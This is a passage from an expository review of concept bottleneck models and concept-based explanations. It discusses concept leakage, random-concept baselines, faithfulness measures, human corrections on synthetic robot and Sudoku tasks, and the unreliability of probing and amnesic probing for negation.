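LLaVA had help achieving even this, because the prompt names the class of the image before asking about the concept. For a face, the prompt gives the person's recorded gender before asking whether there is a moustache, and for a bird it gives the species. LLaVA can answer many of the questions from the class alone. The concept detectors are trained on these answers, so they learn to reproduce whatever LLaVA inferred from the class.

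The leakage results fit this account. Debole and colleagues rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, and train linear classifiers on growing sets of them, starting with the least correlated. They measure leakage as how much better the classifiers do with predicted concepts than with true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. On CelebA, the model trained on LLaVA's answers scores 0.99, and the model trained on human labels scores 0.41. The LLaVA-trained model's predictions for the attributes least related to gender are nearly enough to predict gender.

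VLG-CBM has a similar weakness. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, point out that VLG-CBM's original procedure assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. If "hooked beak" can be positive only in photographs of albatrosses, learning "hooked beak" is nearly the same as learning "albatross". To test this, they replaced every bird concept with a meaningless phrase such as "bird pizza". VLG-CBM still came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network, using only one or two of these phrases per prediction. When they had Grounding DINO look for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped substantially with both meaningless and real concepts.

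The same procedure may explain the one good result for machine labels in the study by Debole and colleagues. Grounding DINO's labels had 97% precision and 90% recall on the birds, compared with 56% and 54% on the faces. The bird attributes come from a vote within each species, so an annotator that considers only the right species' attributes would match them almost automatically. Debole and colleagues instead suggest that annotators do better on concepts and kinds of image that were in their training data.

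The human-labelled bird model could also have reached its concept score of 0.91 by inferring attributes from the species. It starts from a network already trained to recognise the 200 species, and a linear layer computes the 112 attributes from that network's 200 outputs. Those outputs start as species scores, though further training can change them.

### Why meaningless concepts can predict well

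LaBo and LF-CBM do not use the class when they label concepts, yet they also predict labels well from poor concepts. Simple algebra explains how this can happen. Let z be the image's vector, with d numbers, and let each of R concepts be a direction in the same space. Stacked as the rows of a matrix C, the concepts produce R scores, and the final layer multiplies these by its weights W:

prediction = W(Cz) = (WC)z

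Together, the two steps form a single linear classifier applied to the image's vector. If d of the concept directions are linearly independent, the bottleneck can reproduce any linear classifier U, because there are weights W with WC = U. This holds whatever the concepts are called. A set of d random directions is linearly independent with probability 1, so d random concepts are enough.

In practice, far fewer are needed. Random projections roughly preserve distances. After adjusting for overall scale, projecting onto 60 truly random directions typically changes the distance between two points by about 9%, so classes that are far apart in the original space mostly stay apart. A label with only two values is even easier to predict, because a linear classifier needs just one direction. For CelebA, the 39 attribute phrases only have to combine into a direction close to the one that separates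 men from women. Phrases like "goatee" and "wearing lipstick" probably lie near that direction already. CLIP's "goatee" score could be high for men in general, which would make it a good clue to gender but a poor detector of goatees.

On Shapes3d, Debole and colleagues found that the "green object" score in the CLIP-based models also carries information about green and lime floors, walls and objects, so it responds to green anywhere in the scene.

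In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) measured the effect of random concepts directly. They used 512-dimensional CLIP vectors to score each image against random dictionary phrases, then trained a linear layer on the scores. They compared the result with LaBo, which uses concepts that a language model proposed for the task, and with a linear classifier on the full vectors. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

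| Dataset | Number of concepts | Random phrases | Chosen concepts (LaBo) | Full vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 60 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 200 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 77.5 |
| UCF-101 (101 human actions) | 202 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 95.0 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 400 | 52.2 | 65.1 | 71.7 |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 400 | 68.8 | 69.9 | 75.3 |

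On CIFAR-10, sensible concepts improve accuracy by less than two percentage points over random phrases, so an accuracy of 91% is no evidence that the model recognises whiskers or wheels. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) treat this kind of failure as a basic fault of the design. They describe a "linearity problem" that lets recent models bypass their concepts entirely, and propose an entropy-based measure for judging a set of concepts before training.

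For the birds, however, the chosen concepts gain 13 points over random ones, so their wording clearly matters. But this does not show that the model detects the concepts. A language model asked to describe a cardinal will produce phrases whose CLIP vectors lie close to that of "cardinal", and these phrases can do better than random ones by acting as rough names for the class. A random-concept test can show that the words contribute little, but an explanation can pass it and still be circular.

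### Fewer concepts for each prediction

The usual remedy is to limit how many concepts a prediction can use. Wang and Paschke arrange the classes in a tree. For CIFAR-10, the model first decides between animals and vehicles, then between smaller groups, and each decision uses its own small set of concepts. With 60 concepts in total, a prediction depends on about 7 of them instead of 57. Accuracy with chosen concepts is 91.6%, slightly better than LaBo's, while accuracy with random phrases falls to 76.5%.

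The tree makes random concepts less useful mainly because each decision has fewer of them. When Wang and Paschke gave each of the tree's four decision points as many random phrases as the ordinary model had in total, the tree's accuracy closely followed the ordinary model's. The tree also still activates concepts that are absent from the image. In one example, it correctly identifies a belted kingfisher but activates "orange streaks", which the bird in the photograph doesn't have. Wang and Paschke suggest that this happens because CLIP compares whole images with whole phrases and has no explicit way to tie a phrase to a region.

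De Santis and colleagues found a similar limit on the birds. They counted how many concepts account for at least 95% of the total contribution to a class score. When this number was between 3 and 5, real concepts gave better accuracy than random words. From about 10 upwards, the two were similar. Ten concepts is not a long list by the standards of the field, so an explanation short enough to read may still have this problem.

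### A measure that random concepts should fail

Random concepts also expose weaknesses in the measures for judging explanations. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja studied methods that explain a trained network by finding concept directions in its last layer without human labels. Researchers check such an explanation by trying to recompute the network's output from it and measuring how far the result is from the actual output. If the measure works, replacing the concepts with random ones should make the score worse.

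Kumar and Ahuja ran this check on a network that recognises 101 kinds of object. They started with the network's own final weights, an explanation that is perfect by construction. They then randomised the importance of each concept, and finally the concept directions as well. The table shows how often the recomputed output had the same top class as the network's output. ConceptSHAP and ICE are earlier explanation methods, each with its own measure, and SURF (for "surrogate faithfulness") is the new measure.

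| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's measure | ICE's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own weights | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Random importances | 9% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Random importances and directions | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

ConceptSHAP's measure gives the random explanation a far higher score than the perfect one. It trains a small neural network to reconstruct the original activations from the concept scores, and a trained network can undo a random transformation, just as the final layer of a wide bottleneck can. ICE's measure doesn't use the importances, so errors in them don't affect its score.

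SURF has no trainable parts. It multiplies each concept score by the importance given in the explanation and adds up the results:

score for class i = Σ αᵢₖ × (score of concept k), summed over the concepts k

It then compares these scores with the network's for every class, not only the top one. In the middle row, the top class is still right 97.5% of the time, but the error in the class probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, has risen from 0 to 0.86. That is nearly as high as the 0.88 for a completely random explanation.

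By this standard, Kumar and Ahuja found that none of seven existing methods was faithful. In one of their tests, which used CelebA, a network predicted face attributes and five concepts explained each output. Three of the six methods they could apply had an attribute accuracy of about 51% or less. The best method reached 96.6%, but it includes a leftover component that has no interpretation and that its users never see.

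SURF is useful for rejecting explanations whose terms do not add up to the prediction. Like any test of whether concept scores reproduce the output, however, it cannot detect a copied concept. It would give a perfect score to an explanation that labelled a network's "bedroom" direction "bed". CelebA's machine-labelled bottlenecks would easily pass such a test, because their outputs are weighted sums of their concept scores.

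### Concepts taken from the model's own features

De Santis and colleagues derive concepts from what a trained network already represents, rather than asking a language model which concepts should matter. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they show GPT-4.1, a multimodal model from OpenAI, ten images that strongly activate the feature and ten that do not, and have it propose a name. GPT-4.1 then marks the named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images. They use these labels to train the concept layer of a bottleneck model.

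The extra step of relabelling is sensible because a name is only a hypothesis about what a feature responds to, and De Santis and colleagues did not want to attach it to the raw feature unchecked. The resulting model identifies 73.7% of the birds, close to the original network's 76.7%, with about five contributing concepts per class.

Its concepts also seem much easier to detect. On held-out images, the average AUC on the birds was 90%, against 62% for the version of VLG-CBM that looks for every concept in every image. For the worst tenth of concepts, the figures were 79% and 46%. On photographs of skin lesions, the averages were 81% and 73%.

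De Santis and colleagues caution that these scores show only that the concepts are consistent and learnable, because a machine also produced the test labels. If GPT-4.1 marks "hooked beak" whenever a bird looks like a gull, a detector that learns to recognise gulls will match its labels on new images and score highly. Testing on held-out images can reveal that a detector has memorised its training images, but not that the annotator made the same error in both sets.

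Two features of the comparison also favour the new method. Each model is tested on its own concepts with labels from its own annotator, so the difference between 90% and 62% reflects both the quality of the concepts and the consistency of the annotators, GPT-4.1 and Grounding DINO. De Santis and colleagues choose images for annotation by how strongly they activate the feature. Half activate it, mostly near the top of its range, and half do not activate it at all, so many borderline images are missing. The concept layer uses activations from the same network, which already separates most of the remaining images.

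They also compared GPT-4.1's labels with the original human labels for the bird images. The two agreed on 69.5% of images when GPT-4.1 saw 25 at once, and on 74.0% when it saw them one at a time. Without example images of the concept, agreement on the groups of 25 was 65.9%. The human labels are noisy, so perfect agreement is impossible, and how good 74% is depends on how many of the images had the attribute. Still, even with a concept AUC of 90% against GPT-4.1's labels, many of those labels could be wrong. Showing the images one at a time would improve the labels, but for ImageNet, with 2,648 concepts, it would raise the cost from about $370 to $9,250.

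Researchers could still run a within-class test by having people label a small sample of images, such as photos of men with and without neckties. This would need far fewer human labels than training does.

### The price of an explanation

In all of these models, the prediction has to pass through concepts. A general multimodal model can instead give an answer and explain it in words, but asking for the explanation may change the answer. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of multimodal models fell from 93.8% to 90.1% as the required explanations became more formal, which means about 60% more errors.

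This measures how much accuracy the models lose when they have to explain their answers, which matters to anyone deciding whether to require explanations. It is weak evidence about how the models reach their answers. Accuracy could fall because a formal explanation makes the model rely on concepts it detects poorly, which lead it to the wrong answer. It could just as well fall because the format is difficult and causes mistakes unrelated to the concepts. Either way, the drop doesn't show how the model answers when no one asks for an explanation.

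Keeping accuracy intact does not make an explanation more trustworthy, and it can be a sign that the concepts do not constrain the prediction. On CelebA, the machine-labelled bottlenecks were no less accurate than the human-labelled one, and LF-CBM's F1 was four points higher. A likely reason is that LF-CBM could use "goatee" for whatever helps to predict gender. A model that had to use the word only for goatees would have less information and might well be less accurate. A small loss of accuracy can therefore be a sign that the concepts do constrain the prediction.

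## Synthetic robots and Sudoku boards: varying how detectable a concept is

In photographs of faces or birds, nobody knows the exact rule that connects the concepts to the label, so a concept that contributes little to a prediction may be irrelevant or just hard to detect. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzynski, Cheon and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity by generating data with a rule of their own. They know how much each concept matters, and they can make a concept harder to detect without changing its role in the rule.

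### Glorps and Drents

The first task is to sort cartoon robots into two invented types, Glorps and Drents. A robot gets 6 points for each of five features (a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears) and 8 points for pointy feet. It loses 3 points for knees and 2 for elbows. The generator subtracts 16.5, which makes the two types equally common, and draws the label with

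P(Glorp) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4.2 × score))

A robot with a score of 0.5 is a Glorp 89% of the time, and one with a score of 1.5 or more is almost always a Glorp. Only 8% of robots score within 0.5 of zero, so a model that used every feature correctly would be right 99% of the time.

The models see the robots at 32 × 32 pixels. An ordinary network that goes straight from pixels to label reaches 88% accuracy. The basic bottleneck model has one detector per concept, which answers yes or no, and a logistic regression fitted to the true concept values. Skirzynski and colleagues compared five sets of concepts:

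- The true concepts are seven of the eight features in the rule. Elbows are missing, so no one can correct them.
- The annotators' concepts are what people would list after seeing only six of the ten foot shapes in the data. They replace "pointy feet" with those six shapes, which makes twelve concepts.
- The CLIP-labelled concepts are the same twelve, but CLIP supplies the labels.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, wrote the fourth set.
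- The fifth set consists of single words that CLIP ranked highest.

For the last three sets, the bottleneck is LF-CBM, the label-free model from the celebrity faces.

Corrections come from three sources. The first always gives the true value. The second is a simulated expert that is right 80% of the time on every concept. The third is another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is given a sharper, 224-pixel picture of the robot. Each source corrects all of a robot's concepts, but only for robots whose predicted label has more than a 20% chance of changing. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after corrections from each source.

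| Concepts | Before | True values | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 84.5 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Annotators' concepts | 77.6 | 85.7 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| CLIP-labelled concepts | 71.9 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Written by a language model | 72.7 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 41.1 |
| Single words | 74.2 | 68.4 | 58.7 | 49.9 |

The bottleneck starts out less accurate than the direct network, which reaches 88%. Correcting every concept raises the bottleneck above 88% when it uses the true concepts, but not when it uses the annotators' concepts. Four in ten test robots have a foot shape that the annotators never saw. All six foot concepts are false for these robots, so correcting them cannot reveal whether the feet are pointy. The fully corrected model classifies 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

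More flexible designs did not solve this problem, although one of them, the concept embedding model (CEM), did encode the missing feature. A CEM represents each concept by a list of numbers that can hold extra information. Skirzynski and colleagues trained a probe to tell pointy from flat feet using the CEM's foot concepts. It was over 99% accurate on robots with the unseen foot shapes when trained on other robots with those shapes, but between 30% and 90% accurate when trained on the familiar shapes. The CEM therefore encoded the difference between pointy and flat feet, but in a form that a model fitted to familiar feet could not use reliably on unseen ones.

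### A concept that matters and cannot be seen

At 32 pixels, the detector for HasKnees is about as accurate as a coin toss. Correcting at most one concept per robot raises the bottleneck's accuracy from 84.5% to 91.8%, nearly as much as correcting all of them. HasKnees is the concept that most often needs correcting.

The rule shows why one concept makes so much difference. Assume that the features are independent and equally common, which fits the published figures. For 69% of robots, the head, body, mouth, ears, antennae and feet settle the label almost completely. The other 31% have either flat feet and three of the five 6-point features, or pointy feet and two of them. Their label depends on knees and elbows. The best a model can do without seeing elbows then depends on what it receives for knees:

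| Value supplied for knees | Accuracy where knees can matter | Accuracy over all robots |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess, treated as true | 50% | 84% |
| None | 72% | 91% |
| True value | 78% | 93% |

The first and last rows are close to the measured accuracies of 84.5% and 92.0%, so a single useless detector can account for almost the entire gap.

A correct explanation of why a robot is a Drent mentions knees, however badly the model detects them. So does a correct description of the bottleneck's calculation, because the HasKnees detector's output is part of the sum. But a user who reads "Drent, because it has knees" would assume the model had detected knees, when the detector's output is effectively random.

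This failure is unusually easy to notice because the robots' other features carry no information about knees, so a detector that cannot recognize knees scores 50%. In photographs of bedrooms, a detector that could not recognize beds might still score well by responding to lamps and curtains.

### Two correctors with the same average accuracy

The expert and the language model each answer about 80% of concept questions correctly. Yet across the true concepts and the annotators' concepts, the expert's corrections achieve 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieve 11%. On the true concepts alone, the language model's corrections slightly lower accuracy.

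The difference comes from how the mistakes are spread across the concepts. The expert is right about knees 80% of the time and the language model 50%, despite its sharper picture. To average 80% over seven concepts, the language model must be right about 85% of the time on the other six, but the detectors need less help with those. Skirzynski and colleagues confirmed this by swapping only the answers about knees. With one correction per robot, the expert's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.0% and the language model's rose from 83.9% to 88.5%. Swapping the answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

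Even the expert's corrections help less when more of them are made. Accuracy is 88.6% with at most one correction per robot and 86.0% with all of them. Corrections from someone who is right 80% of the time help when the detector performs at chance, but hurt when it is nearly always right.

Average concept accuracy can hide a similar problem in the detectors. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped 40% of the concept labels in the bird training data. Concept accuracy fell from 96.5% to 85.4%, but species accuracy fell from 74.3% to 4.0%. Most of the loss in concept accuracy came from about 23% of the concepts, whose accuracy was 40%, while the others stayed near 99%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all in this less accurate group.

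Park and colleagues suggest that the damaged concepts are more ambiguous. A simpler explanation is that they are mostly the attributes a species has. Always answering "absent" is right about 80% of the time on the bird data, but useless for identifying species. Noisy labels may have pushed the detectors towards that answer, which would make them miss attributes that are present while barely affecting their accuracy on absent ones. Either way, a mean over 112 concepts is a poor measure of how well the detectors identify the few that decide a prediction.

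### Leaving out the hard concept

A rule that admits only concepts easier to detect than the label would exclude HasKnees. Skirzynski and colleagues tested the effect of removing HasKnees by constraining its weight in the final layer to be non-negative. Because the true weight is negative, the fitted weight became zero. A practitioner could easily impose this constraint in good faith, since both types of robot can have knees and the detector cannot recognise them. An accuracy check would not reveal the problem either, since the constrained model's training accuracy was 91.5%, against 93.0% for the original.

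Before corrections, the constrained model was more accurate because it no longer used random guesses about knees. Correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, compared with about 8 for the original model, which ended up more accurate.

Whether to drop a hard concept therefore depends on whether a person will check the model's outputs. If the model runs unattended, a detector that performs at chance can only do harm, so dropping the concept is right. If a radiologist will check the outputs, human help may be most useful on the hardest concepts, and dropping them leaves the radiologist with little to contribute. This assumes that the person can detect concepts that the model can't. The language model's answers about knees were no better than the detector's.

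Passing probabilities to the final layer may avoid the choice. The bottleneck rounds each detector's output to yes or no, so even a detector that cannot detect knees gives a definite answer. If it gave a probability of 0.5 instead, the final layer would make the same predictions as if knees were left out, which by the calculation above gives 91% before corrections and 93% after them. This requires a detector whose probabilities reflect how often it is right, and probabilities can also leak information about the class.

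In some designs, poor detection also weakens the corrections. ProbCBM, a probabilistic bottleneck, replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent", which it trains to match its own detector. If the detector can't distinguish robots with knees from those without, the two vectors come out nearly identical and the correction has little effect. In a variant of the task where 87.5% of robots are Glorps, the label depends on three concepts, two of which the detectors cannot recognise. ProbCBM labelled every robot a Glorp. With up to three true corrections per robot, its accuracy was 87.2%, no better than before, while the basic bottleneck's accuracy rose from 83.9% to 96.6%.

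### Giving a model its own answers

With CLIP-labelled concepts, correcting the concepts to their true values lowers accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, when guessing would give about 50%. The basic bottleneck uses the same twelve concepts but learns them from correct labels, and it reaches 85.7% after correction, so the choice of concepts doesn't explain the drop.

To find the cause, Skirzynski and colleagues "corrected" each model with its own answers. If the model scores "antennae" above the threshold for "present", the correction is "present". This removes the graded score but keeps each concept's value the same. LF-CBM, for instance, replaces the score with a standard high or low one, the 95th or 5th percentile of the scores in training. A model that uses only the concept values should lose no accuracy. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received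 corrections.

| Concepts | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Annotators' concepts | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| CLIP-labelled concepts | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words | −5.2 | −5.2 |

The first two rows are zero by design, because the basic bottleneck already rounds its scores. In the third row, most of the loss occurs even though no concept value changes, so the model must have relied on differences between scores that rounding to yes or no removes. Skirzynski and colleagues conclude that the model relies on leakage. The last two rows are harder to interpret because the generator does not define a true value for every phrase a language model might write, and the identical columns could mean that the "true" values were nearly the same as the model's own answers.

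A drop in accuracy when a model's own answers replace its graded scores does not prove that the model used information beyond the concept values, since graded scores can also express uncertainty. A model that used its scores only to express uncertainty should gain accuracy when true values replace them. The CEM with true concepts lost 16.4 points with its own answers but gained 18.0 with true values, so it used information beyond the concept values and still responded properly to corrections. LF-CBM with CLIP labels lost accuracy in both cases. Part of its loss may come from the replacement scores, because a robot whose scores are all at the 5th or 95th percentile looks unlike anything in the training data.

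Another experiment points to the same weakness in LF-CBM. Park, who built the latent-class bird model, shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that an image of a cat might have a lorry's labels. The accuracy of bottlenecks with yes-or-no concepts fell to about chance. LF-CBM stayed almost as accurate as with the correct labels, although Park had to switch off a filter that would otherwise have rejected every concept.

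Corrections can also do harm by making concepts inconsistent with each other. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment. Its concepts include tumour measurements, percentage changes calculated from them, and flags for changes above a threshold. Correcting more than two randomly chosen concepts made the model less accurate than correcting none. The corrections were true, but a corrected measurement and an uncorrected percentage give the final layer contradictory inputs.

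Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, study models that add unlabelled units to the concept scores. The final layer learns to use the two together, including their mistakes. Correcting a concept while the other units stay fixed can then move the error elsewhere instead of removing it. They prove that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large even when Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage hold almost exactly. Training a model to do well once all its concepts have been corrected does not reliably prevent harm when only a few are corrected, which is how people would normally use it. Penalising every step that makes the prediction worse greatly reduced the problem. A drop after true corrections can therefore have several causes, which the own-answers test helps to tell apart.

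### Skin lesions and birds

Skirzynski and colleagues repeated the corrections on two sets of real images. Derm7pt contains photographs of skin lesions, with seven concepts labelled by clinicians. The other set contains photographs of 25 bird species, for which they used each photograph's original labels, without the vote within species. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Data and source of concept labels | No corrections | A few | All |
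|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, clinicians | 69.0 | 73.6 (up to 2) | 83.8 |
| Skin lesions, CLIP | 69.7 | 60.0 (up to 2) | 68.8 |
| Birds, annotators | 39.6 | 42.5 (up to 10) | 70.6 |
| Birds, CLIP | 84.8 | 83.3 (up to 10) | 44.5 |

On the skin lesions, the two models start out equally accurate and diverge only when their concepts are corrected. Correcting two concepts to their true values lowers the CLIP-labelled model's accuracy by almost 10 points and raises the other's by nearly 5. With all seven concepts corrected, though, the CLIP-labelled model is within a point of its starting accuracy, so the collapse to near chance seen on the robots did not recur.

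On the birds, the CLIP-labelled model is more than twice as accurate as the other model before corrections, but its accuracy falls by 40 points when someone corrects every concept. The "true" values used for the corrections are the judgements of individual online workers, which are often wrong, and the results come from a single training run. Label errors can't explain the whole difference between the models, because correcting with the same labels raised the other model's accuracy by 31 points.

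### Sudoku: concepts that are easier than the label

The second synthetic task reverses the relation between concepts and label. A model classifies a completed 9 × 9 Sudoku grid as valid or invalid. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and 3 × 3 block has no repeated digits, and the grid is valid only if all 27 are true. Each concept depends on nine cells, while the label depends on all 81.

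The test lets a model abstain, as in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024). A model answers only when it is confident enough to meet a target accuracy, and a person can confirm uncertain concepts on the boards it does not answer. With a 99% target and clearly legible digits, the bottleneck answered 79.8% of boards without help, while the direct network answered 2.6%.

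Both models receive the digits from the same trained reader, so errors in reading the digits do not explain the direct network's failure. Skirzynski and colleagues think it probably failed because it must learn the whole rule at once from 600 boards, while the bottleneck can learn the constraints and how to combine them separately. Earlier experiments are consistent with this explanation. In *NeuPSL* (2022), a direct network failed to learn which 4 × 4 grids are valid even when it received the true digits, though it had at most 64 puzzles to learn from. In *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), a direct network scored about 51% on 4 × 4 and 9 × 9 grids, no better than guessing. A method that first works out which pairs of digits differ scored 89.7% on the 4 × 4 grids and 62.2% on the 9 × 9 grids.

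Explanations also work better here. The explanation "Invalid, because the fourth row contains two sevens" uses a concept that is easier to detect than the label, and a user can check it in seconds.

### How concept errors accumulate

The fifteen weak object detectors in the redshift discussion could identify a bedroom reliably because a majority vote tolerates mistakes. The Sudoku rule tolerates very few. On a valid board, one wrong concept is enough to make the board look invalid. If each detector errs with probability ε and the errors are independent, the share of boards with at least one wrong concept is

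1 − (1 − ε)²⁷

This is 24% for ε = 1% and 42% for ε = 2%. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023) gives a similar calculation for solving Sudoku puzzles from images. It cites a ceiling of 74.8% on whole boards for a reader with 99.2% accuracy per digit, because the reader must get about 36 pre-filled digits right on each board.

Skirzynski and colleagues varied legibility by rendering each cell at 50 or 10 pixels. The two calculated rows in the table assume independent errors.

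| | 50 pixels per cell | 10 pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Digit accuracy | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Concept accuracy | 97.5% | 92.3% |
| Boards with a wrong concept, measured | 25.4% | 58.7% |
| Calculated from concept accuracy | 50% | 89% |
| Calculated from digit accuracy | 22% | 59% |
| Boards the bottleneck handles at 99% accuracy | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Boards the direct network handles at 99% accuracy | 2.6% | 4.3% |

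The formula greatly overstates the damage when applied to the concepts, because their errors are not independent. One misread digit can make the concepts for its row, column and block all wrong. At 50 pixels, boards average 0.68 wrong concepts, but these errors all occur on a quarter of the boards, which average 2.7 each. Digit errors are more or less independent, and the same formula applied to the 81 digits comes close to the measured figures. Shared errors do less damage here than independent ones would, although they usually do more in a majority vote.

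A drop of about 5 points in concept accuracy more than doubles the share of boards with a wrong concept and reduces the bottleneck's coverage by 21 points. Depending on the rule, an average concept accuracy above 90% can be excellent or inadequate.

Checking concepts by hand settles only some of the boards that the bottleneck leaves open. At 50 pixels, when a person verifies every concept on the open boards, the share that the bottleneck settles rises to 88.5%, but 42% of the boards it had left open stay open. The remaining problem is the final layer, since every concept on these boards is now correct. That layer is a logistic regression, which adds up evidence, so 25 satisfied constraints can outweigh two violated ones. It gives such a board an 89% probability of being valid. When the rule is known, a developer can write it into the final layer instead of fitting it. In a separate test with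 30% of the training labels flipped, a bottleneck with the written rule lost no accuracy, one with a fitted final layer lost about 5 points, and the direct network lost about 20.

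## Negation in text: a probe that learns the task instead of the concept

The robots' knees were hard to detect because the pictures were only 32 pixels wide. Negation words are easy to detect, since a computer can find "no", "never" or "nobody" by searching the text. Yet a probe trained to detect negation from a language model's activations can detect the model's prediction instead, so circularity can arise even when the concept is easy to detect.

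In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Nobody is making music" contradicts "A woman is playing the violin". In Multi-NLI, a large dataset for this task, negation words in the second sentence correlate with the label "contradiction", so a model could predict contradiction from the word "nobody" without comparing the sentences. Researchers often train a probe for negation to find out whether a model does this, but *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that the probe may not isolate negation.

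### A concept that the probe could learn perfectly

Kumar and colleagues make the conditions as favourable for probing as they can. They assume that the network's activations divide into separate blocks of concept features, which change when someone changes the concept in the text, and task features, which do not. They also assume that a linear probe can separate the examples by concept without error using only the concept features, so the task features can't improve its accuracy.

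Training finds the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary on separable data if training continues long enough.

The main result, Lemma 3.1, needs one more condition, which concerns the examples closest to the boundary of the best probe that uses only the concept features. If the task features also separate these few examples by concept, the max-margin probe gives the task features some weight.

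Four points are enough to show this. The clean probe uses only the concept feature, while the max-margin probe adds the two features with equal weight.

| Concept | Concept feature | Task feature | Distance from clean boundary | Distance from max-margin boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 1 | 1 | √2 |
| Present | 3 | −1 | 3 | √2 |
| Absent | −1 | −1 | 1 | √2 |
| Absent | −3 | 1 | 3 | √2 |

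Both probes classify all four examples correctly, but the clean one has a margin of 1 and the mixed one a margin of √2, or about 1.41. Turning the clean probe towards the task feature by an angle θ puts the two nearest examples at a distance of cos θ + sin θ from the boundary and the other two at 3 cos θ − sin θ. A turn of 10° increases the smaller distance from 1 to 1.16 and reduces the larger one from 3 to 2.78. Turning further keeps increasing the margin until the two distances are equal, at 45°. The general proof uses the same idea. A slight tilt moves the boundary away from the nearest examples, and the others are far enough away that moving closer to them doesn't reduce the margin.

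In this example, the task feature has the same sign as the concept in half the cases, so the two are uncorrelated. Balancing the dataset as a whole is therefore not always enough, because the examples near the boundary also need to be balanced. Adding a positive example at (1, −1) and its mirror image would make the clean probe the best one. Kumar and colleagues prove that when the concept feature is a single number, the probe uses the task features only if they separate the examples nearest the clean boundary.

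The mixed probe is hard to expose because it fails only on unusual inputs. For example, when the concept feature is 1 and the task feature is −2, it outputs "absent" even though the concept is present. It would pass the within-class test, which identifies detectors that use only the class, but not those that combine it with real evidence of the concept.

The lemma shows that the weight on the task features is not zero, but not that it is large. The lemma also assumes that the data are perfectly separable, which may not be true of real activations. Experiments are needed to determine how much this matters in practice.

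### Deleting a concept and measuring the damage

A mixed probe causes particular trouble for methods that delete a concept, such as amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the method as using a linear probe to find the concept's direction in the activations, removing that direction, and measuring how the model's performance changes. If accuracy drops, the analyst concludes that the model was using the concept.

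To delete a direction *w* of length 1 from an activation vector *z*, one subtracts the part of *z* that lies along it:

z′ = z − (w·z)w

A new probe may still find the concept in what remains, so the analyst usually repeats the procedure several times.

Suppose a classifier ignores the concept and predicts the task label from the sign of the task feature, getting all four examples right. Deleting the mixed probe's direction moves both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0), while (3, −1) moves to (2, −2) and (−3, 1) to (−2, 2). The classifier must then guess on two of the four examples, so its expected accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. An analyst would wrongly conclude that it had relied on the concept. Deleting the true concept direction would have left its accuracy at 100%.

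The deletion also fails to remove the concept, because a probe can still detect it from the two examples that remain apart. A second round removes the direction that separates those two and leaves all four examples at (0, 0), where the classifier performs at chance.

Stopping after the first round doesn't solve the problem. The new task feature equals half the old one minus half the concept feature, so a classifier that used to ignore the concept now depends on it. For example, an input with a concept feature of 3 and a task feature of 1 ends up with a task feature of −1 and gets the wrong label.

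Comparing this damage to the damage from deleting random directions would not correct the error, because a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions contains very little of the task feature, while the mixed probe's direction contains a lot of it.

### Sentences, tweets and number words

Kumar and colleagues tested deletion on classifiers that should not depend on the concept, because each was trained only on examples with the same concept value, such as sentence pairs without negation words. They then deleted the concept using probes trained on data with different levels of correlation between the task and concept labels. They measured this correlation by κ, the share of examples in which the two labels agree. At 0.5 the labels are unrelated, and at 1 they always agree.

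| Data | Task | Deleted concept | Final accuracy of the clean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-NLI | Contradiction or not | Negation words | About 50% for every κ above 0.5 |
| Tweets (PAN16) | Does it mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% for every κ above 0.5 |
| Tweets (AAE) | Positive or negative sentiment | Author's race | Below 60% for every κ above 0.5 |
| Synthetic sentences | Does it contain number words? | Length | 50% for every κ |

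The classifiers had not learned to use the deleted concept, so deleting it should not have changed their accuracy. An analyst using amnesic probing would have concluded that all of them relied on it.

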